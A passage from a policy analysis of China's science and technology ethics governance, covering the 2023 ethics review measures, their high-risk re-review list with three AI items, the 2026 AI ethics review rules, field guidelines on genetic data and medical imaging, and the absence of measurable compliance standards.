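Cao Xiuying, Wang Xing and Lyu Dong (2023), in *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考*, link the case to the lack of penalties in most earlier Chinese ethics norms, which they say encouraged unethical research. They think this also hurt scientists, who could not predict what would happen to them once a case caused a public outcry. The argument is plausible, but they do not show that He would have acted differently under stricter rules.

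Cao and colleagues also consider the 2019 trial misconduct rules too vague about breaches of ethics, and the 2022 wording on fraud in ethics approval too narrow. They add that such rules have much less effect because they rank below laws and State Council regulations.

### How ethics reached the department

The leadership approved a plan for the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee in July 2019. The earliest known evidence of the department's own work on ethics is a draft policy that the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology posted on its website for comment on 28 July 2021. CSET's translation of the draft, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), lists the department as the author. The department must have started on ethics somewhat earlier, since it had a full draft by then.

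The General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022 as the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. According to CSET, it closely resembles the draft, so the department had written most of the text that the Party and the government then told every region to carry out.

In these 2022 opinions, the General Offices acknowledged that China's ethics institutions were incomplete and that some fields were well behind others. They called for "ethics first" (伦理先行), meaning that researchers should consider ethics from the start of a project and throughout it. They made universities, laboratories and other research institutions mainly responsible for ethics reviews and gave the ministry an overall supervisory role. They also called for particular attention to life science, medicine and AI.

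No known document lists an ethics division in the department or formally assigns ethics to it. The evidence linking the department to ethics work is indirect. The file number of the 2023 measures on ethics review contains 监, the character for supervision, and the department's guide to responsible research from the same year has a chapter on ethics. An existing division may have taken on the work, or the ministry may have created a new one without announcing it.

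In February 2023 the National Health Commission, the science ministry and two other bodies issued rules on ethics review for life science and medical research involving people. The national committee, which the 2023 reform later made a body of expert advisers, had approved the text, and the State Council had agreed to it. When the science ministry issued its general measures that September, its notice cited the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission instead.

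### From application to approval

The ministry issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (科技伦理审查办法（试行）, 2023) with nine other bodies, including the education, industry and agriculture ministries, the National Health Commission and the military's science commission. The measures are dated 7 September 2023, but the ministry's web page gives 8 October as the publication date. They took effect on 1 December.

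Four kinds of activity need ethics review:

- research on people, including surveys and observation, and any work that uses human samples or personal data;
- research on laboratory animals;
- other work that may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development;
- anything else for which laws or state rules require a review.

An AI project can fall under the first category because of its training data, or under the third because of its possible effects. A model that predicts alloy strength from laboratory measurements would probably fall under neither.

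Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own work. Those working in fields such as life science, medicine and AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves "ethically sensitive" areas, a term the measures do not define. Committees are optional for other institutions. An institution without a suitable committee, or a researcher with no employer, must commission another institution's committee in writing.

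A committee needs at least seven members. They must include scientists from the relevant field, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, both women and men, and people from outside the institution. Terms last up to five years and are renewable. The institution must register a new committee within 30 days on a national platform run by the ministry, and report on the committee's work by 31 March each year.

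The project leader applies with a research plan, a risk assessment, an emergency plan, details of funding and conflicts of interest, and any consent forms. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on the decision. The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for a revised application or reject it, and normally has 30 days to decide. An applicant who disagrees can appeal only to the same committee.

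For projects that involve data and algorithms, the committee checks data security, the protection of personal information and emergency plans. It also considers whether the algorithm is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. After approving a project, it must normally follow up at least once a year, and it can suspend or stop the work. Two members can review a project without the rest of the committee if the risk is no greater than in everyday life or a medical check-up. In a public emergency, the review should normally take no more than 72 hours.

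Offences under the measures include faking an approval, starting work without one and going beyond what the committee approved. Committee members who help with a deception or neglect their duties are also liable. The measures set no scale of penalties, which come from other laws and rules, and serious cases can lead to civil claims or prosecution. This partly addresses the complaint by Cao and colleagues, because researchers can now see which acts are punishable, but not the penalty for each.

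The institution investigates first. If the institution or its head is the suspect, the authority above it investigates instead, or the provincial science authority if there is no higher authority. Provinces and sector ministries supervise reviews in their own areas and organise inquiries into major cases. The science ministry coordinates supervision nationwide, runs the platform and interprets the measures, which do not mention the department. The ministry must consult the national ethics committee on important questions.

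### The high-risk list

The annex to the measures lists seven activities that need a second review by outside experts, and the ministry can change the list. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的解读与实施思考*, single out this expert re-review as a new model.

Four of them concern biology and medicine: creating new species with major effects, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, basic research that alters the DNA of human reproductive cells or early embryos, and clinical research on brain implants for neurological or psychiatric illness. The item on altering DNA is closest to He's experiment but covers only basic research.

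The other three bring in AI:

- **Human-machine systems (人机融合系统):** those with a "relatively strong" influence on people's behaviour, emotions or health. A wearable device that reads a user's mood and tries to change it could fall under this item.
- **Algorithms and public opinion:** models, applications and systems with the capacity for "social mobilisation" (社会动员) through public opinion and for guiding social consciousness. A large news recommendation system is an obvious candidate.
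- **Automated decisions:** "highly autonomous" systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health. A driverless vehicle is one example.

All three items cover research and development, so a company may need a re-review long before it releases a product. None of them has a numerical threshold. The item on public opinion, for example, sets no minimum number of users.

Suppose a provincial hospital is developing software that reads the blood sugar of intensive-care patients and adjusts their insulin without a doctor's approval. A wrong dose could kill, so the project falls into the automated-decision category. If the hospital's ethics committee gives initial approval, the hospital applies to the provincial authority, which appoints at least five experts from outside that committee. They check whether the committee's opinion complies with the rules and assesses the risks properly, and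 two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on the result.

The province should reply within 30 days, and the hospital's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The two stages can therefore take about two months. The hospital must register an approved project within 30 days and normally review it at least every six months. The hospital may skip the re-review if another authority already has to approve the project and makes ethics a condition of approval.

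Suppose the same hospital trains a program to mark possible tumours on CT scans, and a radiologist checks every scan and makes the diagnosis. The project uses patients' data, so it needs an ordinary ethics review. It probably does not need a re-review, because the radiologist still decides. If the hospital later let the program issue diagnoses by itself, the project leader would have to report the change, and the committee would have to consider whether the project belonged on the list.

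In both cases, the hospital's own committee decides whether the project is on the list. This is a weakness because a committee that wants to avoid delay can interpret "highly autonomous" narrowly, so the outside experts may never hear of the project.

### The AI rules led by the industry ministry

Before these measures, the science ministry's website already carried the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (新一代人工智能伦理规范, 2021), which provide that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and remain responsible for what it does. The norms cover the management, development, supply and use of AI. In December 2024 the city of Chongqing included the same four activities in its guide to ethics review, giving the guide a wider scope than the national measures.

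Separate national rules for AI followed in 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had consulted the public in August 2025 on a draft, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The ministry and nine other departments adopted the final version, the *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）, 2026), on 20 March 2026. The ministry announced the measures on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

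In its official explanation, the industry ministry describes the 2023 measures as the general rules and the new ones as their application to AI. Committees must now consider six subjects: human welfare, fairness, control and reliability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. To assess control and reliability, for example, they ask whether a model can handle extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its basic operation. Applicants must describe the algorithm, the sources of the data and the likely users of the product.

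The re-review list for AI contains the same three items as in 2023, but responsibility for it has changed:

| Task | 2023 general measures | 2026 AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating ethics supervision nationwide | Science ministry | Science ministry |
| Governing AI ethics | Not assigned separately | Industry ministry, with other departments |
| Publishing and changing the re-review list | Science ministry | Industry and science ministries, with other departments |
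| Organising re-reviews | Provinces and sector ministries | The same, with the option of using a service centre |
| Running the registration platform | Science ministry | Science ministry, which shares AI records with other departments |
| Interpreting the rules | Science ministry | Industry ministry, with other departments |

The science ministry has therefore kept its general role in AI ethics but lost sole control of the list. The new rules do not mention its supervision department either.

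Provinces and ministries can set up the new service centres at existing institutions to review projects for others, which should help small companies that cannot staff a committee. A centre may not both review and re-review the same project.

The new rules also make it easier to avoid a re-review by exempting projects already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services, provided that those procedures cover ethics. The industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption could remove many projects from the item on public opinion, because those other rules cover recommendation systems and chatbots. The measures do not specify which procedures meet the ethics condition, so the size of the exemption is unclear.

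Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial translation, compares the system to the regulation of medicines because ethics committees and service centres keep reviewing projects after approval and can suspend them when the risks change. The comparison fits these follow-up reviews but not the initial approval. A drug company cannot approve its own drug, but most AI projects are approved by the developer's own committee or by a centre the developer has commissioned.

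In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme for AI ethics review in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the risks that prompted the programme.

### Guidelines for particular fields

The national ethics committee has turned to writing guidelines for specific fields. It produced guidelines on brain-computer interfaces and human genome editing in 2024, and two more in 2026.

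Its life sciences subcommittee wrote the guidelines on human genetic data, which the ministry published on 25 May 2026. Xu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Ethical Guidelines to Regulate Human Genetic Data Research*, explain that such data can identify a person, concern that person's relatives and remain relevant across generations. Researchers should therefore collect only what they need, obtain informed consent and be able to trace all their data to a lawful source. They may not mine the data to violate someone's privacy. Cisema's *China Strengthens Oversight of Human Genetic Data Through New Ethical Guidelines* (2026) notes that the guidelines create no new legal obligations.

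The medical subcommittee's guidelines on AI in medical imaging research followed on 27 August. According to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), patients can withdraw permission to use their data at any time, and doctors must make the final diagnosis. The CT program in the example above would meet the diagnosis requirement.

The imaging guidelines are more technical than the general measures. In *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, Liu Yin (刘垠, 2026) reports that researchers should test whether an algorithm gives consistent results across machines, hospitals and patient groups. They must also irreversibly remove identifying details from scans. Liu's *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究* (2026) adds that researchers may not pass off synthetic scans as real or use them to exaggerate a model's performance. Ethics committees should keep checking whether a model loses accuracy once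 in use.

Cong Bin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, praised the genetic data guidelines as a move from "principled advocacy" to "refined guidance". Three months later Zhang Jun, a hospital radiologist in Shanghai, praised the imaging guidelines in almost the same words. The phrase looks like an official line, so it is poor evidence that the guidelines are precise.

### The lack of measurable standards

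Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sees plenty of agreement on ethics but too little action, Science and Technology Daily reported in November 2026. Jiang thinks ethical principles are hard to apply because nobody has set concrete standards for measuring compliance, and technology is changing faster than the rules. A commentary in the same newspaper that July also called for more detailed ethical and technical standards, and pointed out that China has no law specifically on AI safety.

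The 2023 measures set the size of a review committee, the majority it needs for a decision and its deadlines, but they do not specify how fair or transparent an algorithm must be, so two careful committees could follow the rules and still reach opposite decisions on the same project.

Numerical thresholds fit better in guidelines for individual fields than in a single national rule, which would not solve this problem because the acceptable error rate for a cancer scan has little to do with the right standard for a news feed. The imaging guidelines call for indicators that measure an algorithm's bias, which would let a committee track a project over time. Yet they call only for "appropriate" sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a program detects), so researchers and committees still have to choose the figure.

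Much therefore depends on the committees' members. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University told Zhang Fan (张帆, 2026, *AI与伦理*) that their ability varies widely between institutions. Liu wants committees to include specialists in the technology under review or at least to hire independent advisers. The 2023 measures allow committees to invite such advisers but do not require it in ordinary reviews.

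Some of the missing standards may come from outside the government. The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics (中国科技伦理学会) began work on 27 November 2026 at Fudan University in Shanghai, with the computer scientist Mei Hong as its first president. The General Offices had called for such a society in their 2022 opinions. Xinhua reported that the society comes under the China Association for Science and Technology, a national organisation of scientists that also signed the 2023 measures.

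The society is an academic association, separate from the department and the national ethics committee. It plans to do research, help draft standards, and offer advice and training. The 2023 measures allow scientific societies to write detailed review rules for their own fields, so the society could propose the kind of standards Jiang wants. It would need the ministries to make them binding.
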